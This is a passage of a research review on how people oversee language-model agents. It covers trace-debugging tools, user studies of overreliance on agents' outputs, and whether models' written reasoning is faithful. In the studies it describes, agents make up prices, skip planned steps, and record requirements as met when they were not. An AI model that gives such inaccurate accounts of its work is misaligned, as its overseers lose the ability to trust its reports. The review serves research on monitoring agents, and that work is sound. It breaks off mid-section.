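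The prediction step revealed a false expectation. Before the first task, six of the 11 students thought ChatGPT would provide all the information they needed, and afterwards all 11 said it had provided only some. The students also reported many failures, including invented functions and advice that missed the actual problem. But they couldn't see how ChatGPT reached its answers, so when the researchers asked why it behaved as it did, they could only guess. One student plausibly attributed the invented answers to missing documentation, but nothing on the screen could confirm this. The study also had no group that used ChatGPT without the questions, so it can't show whether the questions helped students find more faults.

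*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes another tool modelled on the military's after-action review. A person and an AI agent, which can be a language-model agent, build a house together in Minecraft. The person then replays both players' views side by side and questions GPT-4, which has a log of events and a description of the agent. The researchers proposed an experiment that would disturb the agent's perception, decisions or actions and test whether people could tell why it was behaving oddly, but they had not yet run it. GPT-4's answers would also need checking, because earlier studies cited in the paper found that language models described robots' logs clearly but not always accurately.

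The four questions would transfer easily enough to agent runs. The woman whose agent bought a ticket for the wrong Friday could write down that it should have requested June 12, look up what it did request, and then check whether the text the model received included her correction. But a long run may have hundreds of steps, and nobody will answer four questions about each, so she would first need something like Jane's timeline.

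More recently, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an overview of this kind, but not a procedure for using it. In *From Review to Reuse*, they turned the traces of finished runs into diagrams of the steps the agent had taken. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs that contained errors in the prompt or in the agent's work. They understood the runs better and detected more errors with the diagram than without it, but they succeeded mainly when they checked several sources of evidence against one another. A procedure could require this cross-checking, which the diagram didn't, but whether that would help people who don't already cross-check is untested.

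## How do developers find faults in the record of a language-model agent's run?

Developers mostly find faults by reading the run's record, which is slow because most of it has nothing to do with the fault. Since 2025, researchers have built tools that summarize a run, map it or let a developer replay part of it. People usually found more faults with these tools than with plain logs. But the studies are small, and in some of them the researchers could not check whether the reported faults were real.

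### What a trace contains and why it is hard to read

A raw log lists every prompt, model response, tool call and tool result in one long sequence. Prompts often repeat standard instructions, so only a small part of each may be new.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites a study of coding agents in which the average run ranged from 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the agent. A run of 1.2 million tokens is roughly 900,000 words, which would take 60 hours to read at 250 words a minute. *AgentFixer* (2026) describes a failed step in a 200-megabyte log.

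Much shorter traces are hard to read too. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) studied two failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of five agents. One agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and instructs the others, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The runs contained 71 and 90 messages (6,368 and 7,230 words), and each would take less than half an hour to read.

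In one run, a team of agents had to find how many at bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had that season, and it gave the wrong number. People who read the trace found that the web agent had misread the table of statistics and that the orchestrator had not told it to sort the table first. The agents also tended to return the figures for a famous Yankees player. Mistakes like these may not produce an error message.

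The errors that a log flags can be harmless. One of the eight developers interviewed for *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that later actions can make up for one that failed. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a user of its tool, VibeTrace. An agent had to compare two ways of building an interface and present the result as a web page, but it never produced the page. The trace showed three errors: a web search had hit a usage limit, a command was too long, and a tool call was invalid. The first didn't matter, because later searches worked. The other two both happened because the agent hadn't been given a tool for writing files. It tried to fit its notes into one very long command, then called a writing tool it didn't have.

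The information a developer needs is often in the trace, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. It also found that in one public set of runs, 45% of the failures were crashes caused by the model provider's content filter, after which the scaffold gave a final answer that no agent had produced. A developer who mistook this answer for the model's conclusion would look for reasoning that never took place.

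### What the tools show

**Summaries.** AgentStepper uses a language model to summarize each event in one sentence that focuses on what changed since the previous event. DiLLS shows a run at three levels of detail. The top level shows the agents' plans and how far each one got, the middle level shows the operations within each action, and the bottom level shows the original log. For the theater-ticket agent, the top level might show the plan "find the show and buy a seat", the middle level might show the attempts to buy the seat, and the bottom level might show the exact text of each call to the booking tool.

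A summary helps a developer decide where to start reading, but it can leave out an important detail, such as a changed date. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who questioned how reliable agent-written summaries were and preferred evidence of what the agent had done.

Some tools draw a run as a map. VibeTrace shows it as a chain of icons, with failed actions in red. A developer can see where the work branched and which steps took longest, then click on a step to read it. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also labels the connections between steps. If a test fails, the connection to the agent's next thought is labelled "misinterpretation" when the thought draws the wrong conclusion from the result, and "no influence" when it ignores the result.

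Labels like these come close to locating a fault, but someone has to assign them. Sajadi and colleagues cite an earlier project in which labeling 120 runs by hand took months. They tested TraceView only by asking five researchers to rate it. The researchers' ratings of whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5 on a 5-point scale.

Developers can compare repeated runs of the same task, since an agent can succeed once and fail the next time. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lines up the runs by shared milestones, such as finding out how a database is organized, even if the agents reached them in different ways. The developer can then see which milestone the failed runs missed and read that part of the log. The evaluation consisted of a case study and expert interviews, so it doesn't show how many faults people find this way.

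AgentStepper saves a copy of the agent's files after every tool call and shows what changed. A developer can then compare what a tool reported with what it did. For the ticket agent, a developer could similarly check the booking tool's "confirmed" response against the theater's records.

A breakpoint is a place where the run pauses. AgentStepper can pause the run before or after every call to the model or a tool, and the developer can read or change the text before letting the run continue. With the ticket agent, a developer could pause just before the model chooses a date and check whether its input includes the correction to June 12.

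### Editing a message and running the agents again

Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger after interviewing five Microsoft developers, who had been saving whole runs as text files and reading them afterwards. To test a change, they had to restart the run from the beginning. AGDebugger lets developers edit any earlier message and continue from there, and a diagram shows where the new version branches off.

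To make this possible, the tool saves the state of every agent before each message. This saved state is approximate. For the web agent, it includes the page address and the position on the page, but not everything the website was doing. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed.

The researchers first asked six people with experience of language models to diagnose the two failed runs, one with AGDebugger and the other with a version that had no editing or diagram. They had 15 minutes for each run and, with the full tool, spent about ten minutes reading before they edited anything. Five of the six preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit messages, but they described the errors equally well with both versions. The study provides no evidence that editing helped them locate faults, though six people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

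Eight other people then received a list of the errors that the first group had found, and had 30 minutes to get one of the runs to produce the right answer. They made 24 edits:

| Type of edit | Number | Example from the baseball task |
|---|---|---|
| Make an instruction more specific | 14 | Sort the table by walks and use the first row |
| Simplify an instruction | 5 | Ask only who had the most walks |
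| Change the plan | 5 | Suggest looking for a programming library with baseball statistics |

Only two of the eight got the right answer, although all had started with a list of what was wrong. Those two had edited messages near the beginning of the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that a late edit may have little effect because the model's input still contains all the earlier messages. This is plausible, but two successes are not much evidence for it.

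Participants also struggled to tell whether an edit had made any difference. A model can respond differently to the same text, and the effect of an edit may not appear until several messages later. After several attempts, one participant resorted to capital letters to stop the agents from summarizing a whole page.

Suppose an agent succeeds in three out of ten runs from a certain message. If a developer edits that message and the next run succeeds, it had a 30% chance of succeeding without the edit. The developer would have to run both versions several times to find out whether the edit helped. A later section covers other researchers' measurements of the effects of restarting from a chosen step.

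Interpreting a rerun also takes some knowledge of how the agents work. The web agent could carry out only one action per instruction, so edits failed when participants told it to visit three websites and report back. Someone who didn't know about the limit could easily conclude that the new plan was bad, when the web agent had never carried it out. No participants changed the agents' settings, apparently because they were afraid of breaking something they didn't understand.

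### Finding faults in the program around the model

Hutter and Pradel tested whether people could find known faults. Their 12 participants were computer science students and doctoral researchers, four of whom knew nothing about language-model agents. Half used AgentStepper, and the other half read the original logs in an ordinary code editor.

Everyone first had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which a coding agent, SWE-Agent, got stuck making the same edit over and over. They then had 12 minutes to find a fault in each of two other agents:

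| Task | Original logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about SWE-Agent's run | 64% | 67% |
| Find the fault in RepairAgent | 1 of 6 people | 3 of 5 people |
| Find the fault in ExecutionAgent | 1 of 6 people | 3 of 5 people |

The paper calls the scores in the first row means in its abstract and medians in its results. The second group has only five people in the other rows because the researchers excluded someone who had already worked with both agents. Across the two tasks, people found the fault in 2 of 12 attempts with the logs (17%) and 6 of 10 with AgentStepper (60%).

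RepairAgent was trying to fix a Java library. The model proposed a change to the code and called a tool to make it, and the tool reported success, but a fault in the scaffold had prevented the change from reaching the files. In the log, the run looks like a repair that didn't work, so a reader might well blame the model's proposed change. A user of AgentStepper could look at the file history and see that the code hadn't changed.

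The two groups therefore had different information as well as different displays. Someone with only the log would have had to infer from later events that the files were unchanged. File changes are less obviously relevant to the other task, where a fault in the program kept ExecutionAgent from connecting to the isolated environment where it was supposed to run tests. Hutter and Pradel also credit the one-sentence summaries, which made it easier to look things up.

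Developers can find a fault with only a partial understanding of the agent, as in the RepairAgent task. Participants had to know that a successful edit should change a file and that the scaffold, not the model, carries out the edit, but they didn't need to know why the model had proposed that repair.

The study can't rule out that understanding a run in general helps people find faults. Scores on the first task were similar, but its questions were about a different agent from the two with faults. Perhaps the people who understood RepairAgent's run best were also the ones who found its fault.

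Both faults were in the scaffold, and AgentStepper is probably well suited to finding faults there. If RepairAgent had applied the change but the repair had been wrong, the file history would have shown the change correctly, and the developer would still have had to work out what was wrong with the code and what had led the model to write it. AgentStepper shows the model's input and output, but not what happens between them.

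The results are also less conclusive than the paper suggests. It reports a statistically significant difference on each of the two faults. But if the tool made no difference, and the same four of the 11 people would have found a fault with or without it, the chance that at least three of them would be in the AgentStepper group is 65 in 330, or about 20%. Combining the tasks lowers this to about 5%, but that calculation treats two attempts by the same person as unrelated. The result is promising, and a larger study with faults in the model's inferences would be worth doing.

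### Newer tests of fault finding

Yan and colleagues tested VibeTrace, which is built on the coding agent OpenCode, with 20 people who had experience of coding agents. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real runs, five using VibeTrace and five using OpenCode's normal display. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. People got 95% right with VibeTrace, taking an average of 44 seconds a question, and 76% right with the normal display, taking 100 seconds. Both differences are statistically significant.

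These questions had known answers, so the results are good evidence that a clearer display helps people interpret part of a run. Finding a fault in practice is harder. The researchers had already chosen the excerpt, so participants didn't have to search a long trace, and the possible answers were on the screen. The overall scores also combine questions about faults with questions about ordinary events.

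Sheng and colleagues gave developers a task closer to real fault-finding. Twelve developers each examined two complete failed runs of Magentic-One, with 20 minutes for each run. They used DiLLS for one run and a chronological log for the other. The developers reported an average of 3.67 problems per run when using DiLLS and 2.25 when using the log.

Most of the gain came from finding impractical plans and planned actions that the agents skipped. To notice a skipped action, a developer has to compare the plan with everything the agents did afterwards, which may appear many pages later in the log. One participant said he had to keep scrolling back and forth in the log to make such comparisons. Another had never realized that agents could skip a planned step.

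The researchers had no list of correct answers, so nobody knows how many of the reported problems were real. They asked participants to support each problem with evidence from the run, and measured how much the participants agreed. Three people studied each run with each display, and all three reported the same problem in 58% of cases with DiLLS and 20% with the log.

Agreement is some evidence of accuracy, but the three people may have agreed because they had all read the same summary. DiLLS produces its summaries partly by having the agents' own model assess their progress, and these assessments can be wrong. In one run, the agents revised their plan and found the same web address as before, which the system counted as progress. A participant noticed the mistake only because she looked at the details. The mistake was useful here because it showed that the agents did not consider earlier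 plans when judging their progress.

Participants were also more confident with DiLLS, at 4.50 out of 5 compared with 3.42. The study had no correct answers to check theirs against, so it can't show whether that confidence was justified.

### Tools that suggest the diagnosis

Some tools also show the developer what went wrong. For *XAgen*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 people who worked with teams of agents, including two specialists in other fields who knew little about AI. One developer, whose code processed one agent's output before passing it to the next, said it was frustrating to work out whether the agent or the code was wrong. Another sometimes waited ten minutes to check a single fix.

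XAgen displays a run as a flowchart and lets users comment on each output. A second language model scores the outputs against the goals of the task and generates explanations for the scores. In a study of XAgen, eight people tried to improve two teams of agents that the researchers had deliberately set up badly, one for designing web pages and the other for writing reviews of academic research. Participants rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction than a combination of raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial monitoring tool.

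These are opinions, and Wang and colleagues leave measures such as how long people take to identify errors for future work. Some participants copied the judge's reasons straight into the agents' instructions, and one said the judge's feedback was sometimes more thorough than their own. Copying saves time if the judge is right, but the study didn't measure how often it was.

Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, did measure how well people identified the cause. Joshi's system turns a coding agent's trace into a report with a diagram, a root cause and suggested repairs. Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each looked at three failures. They had only the raw trace for one, the trace and an explanation from a chatbot of their choice for another, and Joshi's report for the third. These were their average scores for identifying the root cause:

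| Participants | Raw trace | Trace and chatbot | Joshi's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical | 18% | 52% | 76% |

Developers needed an average of 8.4 minutes to understand a failure from the raw trace, 5.2 with the chatbot and 3.0 with the report.

The report states the root cause, so the test partly measured whether people could repeat an answer a language model had given them. The system's classifier put 26 of the study's 32 failures into the right category, so a developer who always believed it would have been misled about the other six. Each person saw only one failure in each condition, so some of the differences may come from which failures they happened to get.

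The collection of failures is also rather artificial. Joshi deliberately varied how many attempts the agent could make, from one to ten, and 18 of the 32 failures were runs that reached the limit, a cause that is easy to state and recognize. The paper is inconsistent about the rest, since its text says that 43.8% of the failures were planning failures but its table lists only one.

Even so, the chatbot raised developers' average score from 42% to 68%, and they can get this kind of help without a special tool. But the runs were short, with a limit of ten attempts, and a chatbot may do much worse with a trace of a million tokens.

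## Why do users miss faults when the agent's process looks reasonable?

In most of the studies so far, people knew that the agent had failed and had to find out why. Someone who comes back to a finished task first has to decide whether the result is right, often with only the result and a record of how the agent got there. If the record looks sensible, many people accept a wrong result.

Researchers call accepting an AI system's wrong outputs overreliance, and usually measure it as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos wrote that explanations did not appear to reduce overreliance and might even increase it. They suspected that people rarely think through each recommendation and its explanation, and instead develop general rules about when to follow the AI. They were writing about systems that advise on single decisions.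 An agent takes many actions, so users have more to check and see more steps that can look right.

### A web agent and the record of its work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files. It displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some familiarity with agents, so they probably did better than most users would.

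In the first study, people ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets.

In the aquarium task, the agent's most common problem was failing to find the youth price and estimating it instead, which happened six times. Three of the affected participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which also affected the price. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." So the ten wrong results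 include cases where people noticed a fault but couldn't correct it, and cases where they chose to ignore their doubts.

Users can easily miss an estimated price because everything around it can be correct. The agent may compare the right two options and do the arithmetic properly, but make up one of the prices.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation summary was a short written account with links to screenshots. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a check mark next to each requirement the agent had apparently met. People used each summary to judge three finished tasks, two with wrong results and one with a right result. They could also open the full record.

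| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time on wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The ranking is weak evidence that a specification works better than a flowchart. The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. Each summary came with its own tasks, so the specification may have had the easier errors. People also spent the most time with the specification and went back to the full record more often.

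Half of the participants justified accepting a wrong result by saying that the process seemed reasonable or logical. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." The process may well have been reasonable, since an agent can go to the right website, open the right page and then misread it. A flowchart of that run would look the same as that of a successful run.

An overview of the process can reveal a step that the agent left out. One participant correctly rejected a result because the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, as the task required. But an overview is much less useful for finding a step that the agent carried out badly.

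### Faster and more confident, but no more faults found

The third study tested a new interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the record. It marked a requirement with a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary one. Half of the results were wrong.

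| | Ordinary interface | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to identify a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which makes it possible to compare effects on things as different as seconds and confidence ratings:

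g = (difference between the averages ÷ standard deviation) × (1 − 3/(4 × df − 1))

The second part corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. In it, df is the number of judgments minus two. The averages in the paper imply that people identified 13 wrong results with each interface, so df is 24. The new interface saved 41.2 seconds and the standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, which gives −41.2/61.7 = −0.67. The correction changes this to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

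The time saving could be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the effect on participants' confidence only just excludes zero, and the calculation treats several judgments by the same person as if they came from different people. Both results should be tested in a larger study.

The accuracy result is worse for the new interface than the table suggests. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right results, because people rejected two of them with the ordinary interface and none with the new one.

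The check marks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own record, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met got a green check mark. Participants also tended to check whatever had a clear answer, such as a calculation or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, found a similar pattern with AI advice in a game and a simulated radiology task. Explanations made people faster but did not reduce the errors from over-relying on the system, and sometimes increased them.

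### Code that passes its checks

A passed test can reassure people just as a sensible plan can. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people each do six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

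People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so confidence barely indicated whether the code was right. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes for the defects people caught and 5.8 for those they missed.

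One task was to add up each gym member's charges. The silent defect made the program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. A simple way to expose it is to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should add up to zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose it.

| How the defect got through | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
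| The person made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| The person tested a specific risk, but the test produced no evidence of this defect | 5 |
| The person produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| The person recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

People did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain most of them. The hard part was thinking of a check that could fail. People fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases (74%) where they ran a test that exposed it, but in only two of the other 36, both times by reading and editing the code.

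Thinking of such a test takes some knowledge of programming. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The defects also varied in difficulty. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a program that merged two classes when one started just as the other ended. With a different set of defects, the overall fix rate could easily have been 20% or 60%.

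The share of silent defects that people fixed rose from 28% to 51% after the researchers showed them how their solutions to the first three tasks had performed. They were no more likely than before to make extra checks (92% and 91%), but their checks were better targeted. Practice may account for part of the improvement.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct piece of code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only suggestive.

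### How developers check agents' work

Developers use similar shortcuts at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did most of their checking afterwards, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four rules of thumb that made it manageable.

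Some users reviewed the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Some treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct, but the silent defects got through because the supplied tests didn't cover everything. One developer argued, correctly, that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the customer wanted.

Developers also trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject, which is when they were least able to catch its mistakes. One shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer if the answers agreed. This helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

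These shortcuts can be reasonable. Many of the developers gave agents small tasks whose results were easy to test, and some accepted code without reviewing it only for prototypes. One developer, who worked on part of a larger system, read and approved every line. The interviews can't show how many faults each shortcut lets through, because nobody checked the developers' code.

The fourth rule of thumb was that a quick look over the agent's output and summaries would reveal any problems. This works if faults are easy to notice, but an early study of game replays suggests that important events often aren't. For *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2018), Penney, Dodge and colleagues asked ten pairs of StarCraft II players to review a 16-minute game and write down the decisions critical to its outcome. The pairs believed that one of the game's players was an AI agent, though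 both were human professionals.

Eight of the ten pairs counted building a new base as a critical decision, yet seven of them missed at least one new base. Penney and colleagues identified nine cases in which something else had distracted a pair, and eight of these involved soldiers who were fighting or looked as if they might. Pairs also stopped writing down scouting decisions once the fighting started, although the players kept scouting. The pairs could pause and rewind at any time, but some missed even a base built 90 seconds into the game, when there were only 13 objects to look at.

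A red error message in an agent's trace probably attracts attention. The trace described earlier, in which a failed web search turned out to be harmless, had several such messages. An estimated ticket price doesn't trigger an error message, so users may be more likely to miss it.

### Do explanations help only when they make an answer easier to check?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws a route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

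Many explanations instead describe what influenced the AI. For example, a program might wrongly classify a film review as positive and highlight the phrases of praise that led it to this answer, even though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld call this problem "plausible but wrong", and something similar happened with the flowcharts.

If people can check answers easily, even a poor AI can be useful. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who gets 80% of answers right alone and an AI that gets 10% right. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, and works out the other answers alone, they will get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right.

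Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments as evidence. In five, the explanation made the answer easy to verify, and the person and AI together did better than either alone in all five. In the other 24, the explanation didn't make the answer easy to verify, and the person and AI together did better than either alone in only three. In those three, the person and AI together also did better when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. But Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, so whether an explanation helped may have influenced how they classified it.

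Experiments that vary how hard it is to check the AI's answer avoid this problem. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five such experiments, with 731 participants in total. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

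In the first experiment, seeing the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, although the researchers had expected it to help in the 25-square ones. In later experiments, routes reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, and people relied less on wrong suggestions when they could earn more for a right answer. These results are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, and they support Fok and Weld, who count the study among their five successes.

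Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. A simple version of this is that a check is worthwhile if:

chance the result is wrong × chance the check would show it × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose an $80 theater ticket has a 5% chance of being for the wrong date. Checking the ticket would certainly reveal the mistake, so the check is worth 0.05 × 1 × $80 = $4, which easily justifies a few seconds' work. For most people, $4 doesn't justify spending half an hour reading the agent's trace. If the agent's plan looks sensible enough that the buyer puts the chance of a mistake at 1%, even checking the ticket seems worth only 80 cents.

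A reasonable-looking process may mislead people by lowering their estimate of the chance that the result is wrong, whether or not the result is more likely to be right. The programmers who missed silent defects may instead have overestimated the chance that a generic check would reveal a problem. Neither study measured these estimates, but these explanations fit both the missed faults and the high confidence.

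### Where cheap checking was not enough

The agent studies only partly support the verifiability argument. As the argument predicts, people did better with a list of requirements they could check than with a flowchart, though that comparison may be weak evidence. But the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made checking even easier, and people caught no more wrong results than before.

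Users may have missed faults because the new interface made it easier to verify what the agent had found, but not what it had missed. Fok and Weld describe a version of the maze problem in which the AI must say which of three exits is closest. A route to one exit proves that someone can reach it, but a person needs to see the routes to the other two to know whether it is the closest. Many tasks for web agents are like this. Screenshots of five tuna recipes don't rule out a sixth, and in most of the failed attempts at that task, the agent hadn't scrolled to the examples in the appetizer section. One participant in the third study said of the agent's search, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

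The third study's result may also have more mundane explanations. Participants could use the browser, and many did the task themselves, which would have reduced any difference between the interfaces. Twelve participants may also have been too few to detect a moderate improvement.

Users could check for the silent defects in seconds, but only if they knew what to test. Fok and Weld acknowledge that people need enough knowledge of a task to recognize a correct answer. With agents, they often also need enough to work out what to test. A display could help by listing the requirements that nobody has tested yet. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest something similar but haven't tried it.

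Another approach, which Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these measures reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more of the AI's correct answers. For a user whose agent is nearly always right, they could easily do more harm than good.

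Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about a single answer, and say that explanations may be more useful for debugging. They consider it largely unimportant whether an explanation of a single answer accurately describes how the AI reached it. For example, a route through a maze verifies the answer even if the AI reached that answer some other way. Accuracy matters much more when someone is trying to locate a fault. A buyer can tell from the wrong date on a ticket that something went wrong, but to find out whether the summary omitted her correction or the model failed to use it, she needs an accurate record of what the agent did.

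## Does an agent's written reasoning show what drove its decision?

Many language models write step-by-step reasoning before they answer or act, and users are now more likely to see this text than any other explanation of an agent's behavior. Eight of the nine experienced users surveyed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) said they reviewed such text sometimes or often. This text is a sensible place to start looking for a fault, because it often influences what the agent does next and many mistakes are visible in it. But it leaves out some of the influences on a decision, and people are poor at telling which sentences mattered.

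A reader can misplace a fault for two separate reasons. The first is that the written reasoning may not reflect what determined the output. Suppose the ticket agent writes "the user wants June 5" and then buys a ticket for June 5. The sentence may have had no effect, because the model had already selected that date and would have bought the same ticket whatever it wrote. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects what determined the output, which is much the same as calling an explanation sound. The second reason is that the text may reflect the model's computation well enough, but the reader blames the wrong sentence.

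### Can people tell which sentences mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify the sentences that influence later ones. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 grade-school math problems. They then deleted one earlier sentence at a time from the reasoning and had the model write a later sentence again:

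sentence c is a cause of sentence t if deleting only c makes the model write a different t

The model always chose its most probable next word, so any change came from the deletion, not chance. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and left out the rest.

One problem asks how many meters James runs in a week if he runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. Participants saw the model's reasoning up to the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." They had to say which of four earlier sentences the model needed in order to write it:

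| Option | Earlier sentence | Does deleting it change the later sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" | No |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 meters | No |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | Yes |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." | No |

The model doesn't need B, because it can still read the length of a sprint in the original problem. B is nonetheless the natural choice because it contains that number. Without C, the model begins the next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. Participants saw this replacement as a hint.

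Eighty people, all native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 of these questions each. They got 29% right on average, while guessing would get about 25%, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a background in science or engineering nor experience with AI made a detectable difference. People who took longer over a question did no better on it.

The average combines 38% accuracy on DeepSeek-R1's text with 21% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. So people could tell something from DeepSeek-R1's text, but their intuitions about Qwen-3's misled them. Only about half of the 50 questions came from each model, though, so some of the gap may be due to the particular questions.

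Following the majority didn't help much. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. The body of the paper reports that this answer was right 40% of the time, or on 10 of the 25. The abstract gives 42%, which must be wrong if it refers to the same 25 questions, since 11 right answers would be 44%. If the popular answers were unrelated to the right ones, 10 or more would still match by chance about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the majority did better than guessing.

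These results are less discouraging than they seem for a person tracing a fault, who wants to know which sentence changed the outcome, because the test didn't measure that. Sentence C affects how the model sets out its work, but the model would almost certainly conclude that James runs 540 meters with or without it. Both models solved every problem in the study.

Deleting one sentence at a time also misses causes whose information appears elsewhere. If two sentences both give the date as June 5, deleting either one leaves the other, so neither counts as a cause, although deleting both might change the purchase. In easy arithmetic, the problem contains most of the facts in the reasoning, so the sentences that look important to a reader often repeat information that is still there after they are deleted. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they used easy problems and asked about only one direct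 cause at a time. They also couldn't test systems such as Claude and ChatGPT, because they had no direct access to those systems' reasoning.

People can also miss plain mistakes in the text. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people reasoning with planted errors and found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. Omissions were the hardest errors to detect. This is a problem for locating faults, because an agent's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its decision.

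### How much does the wording reveal?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured something closer to what a person looking for a fault needs. They had a model finish a math problem 50 times from each step of its reasoning, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as in the original run:

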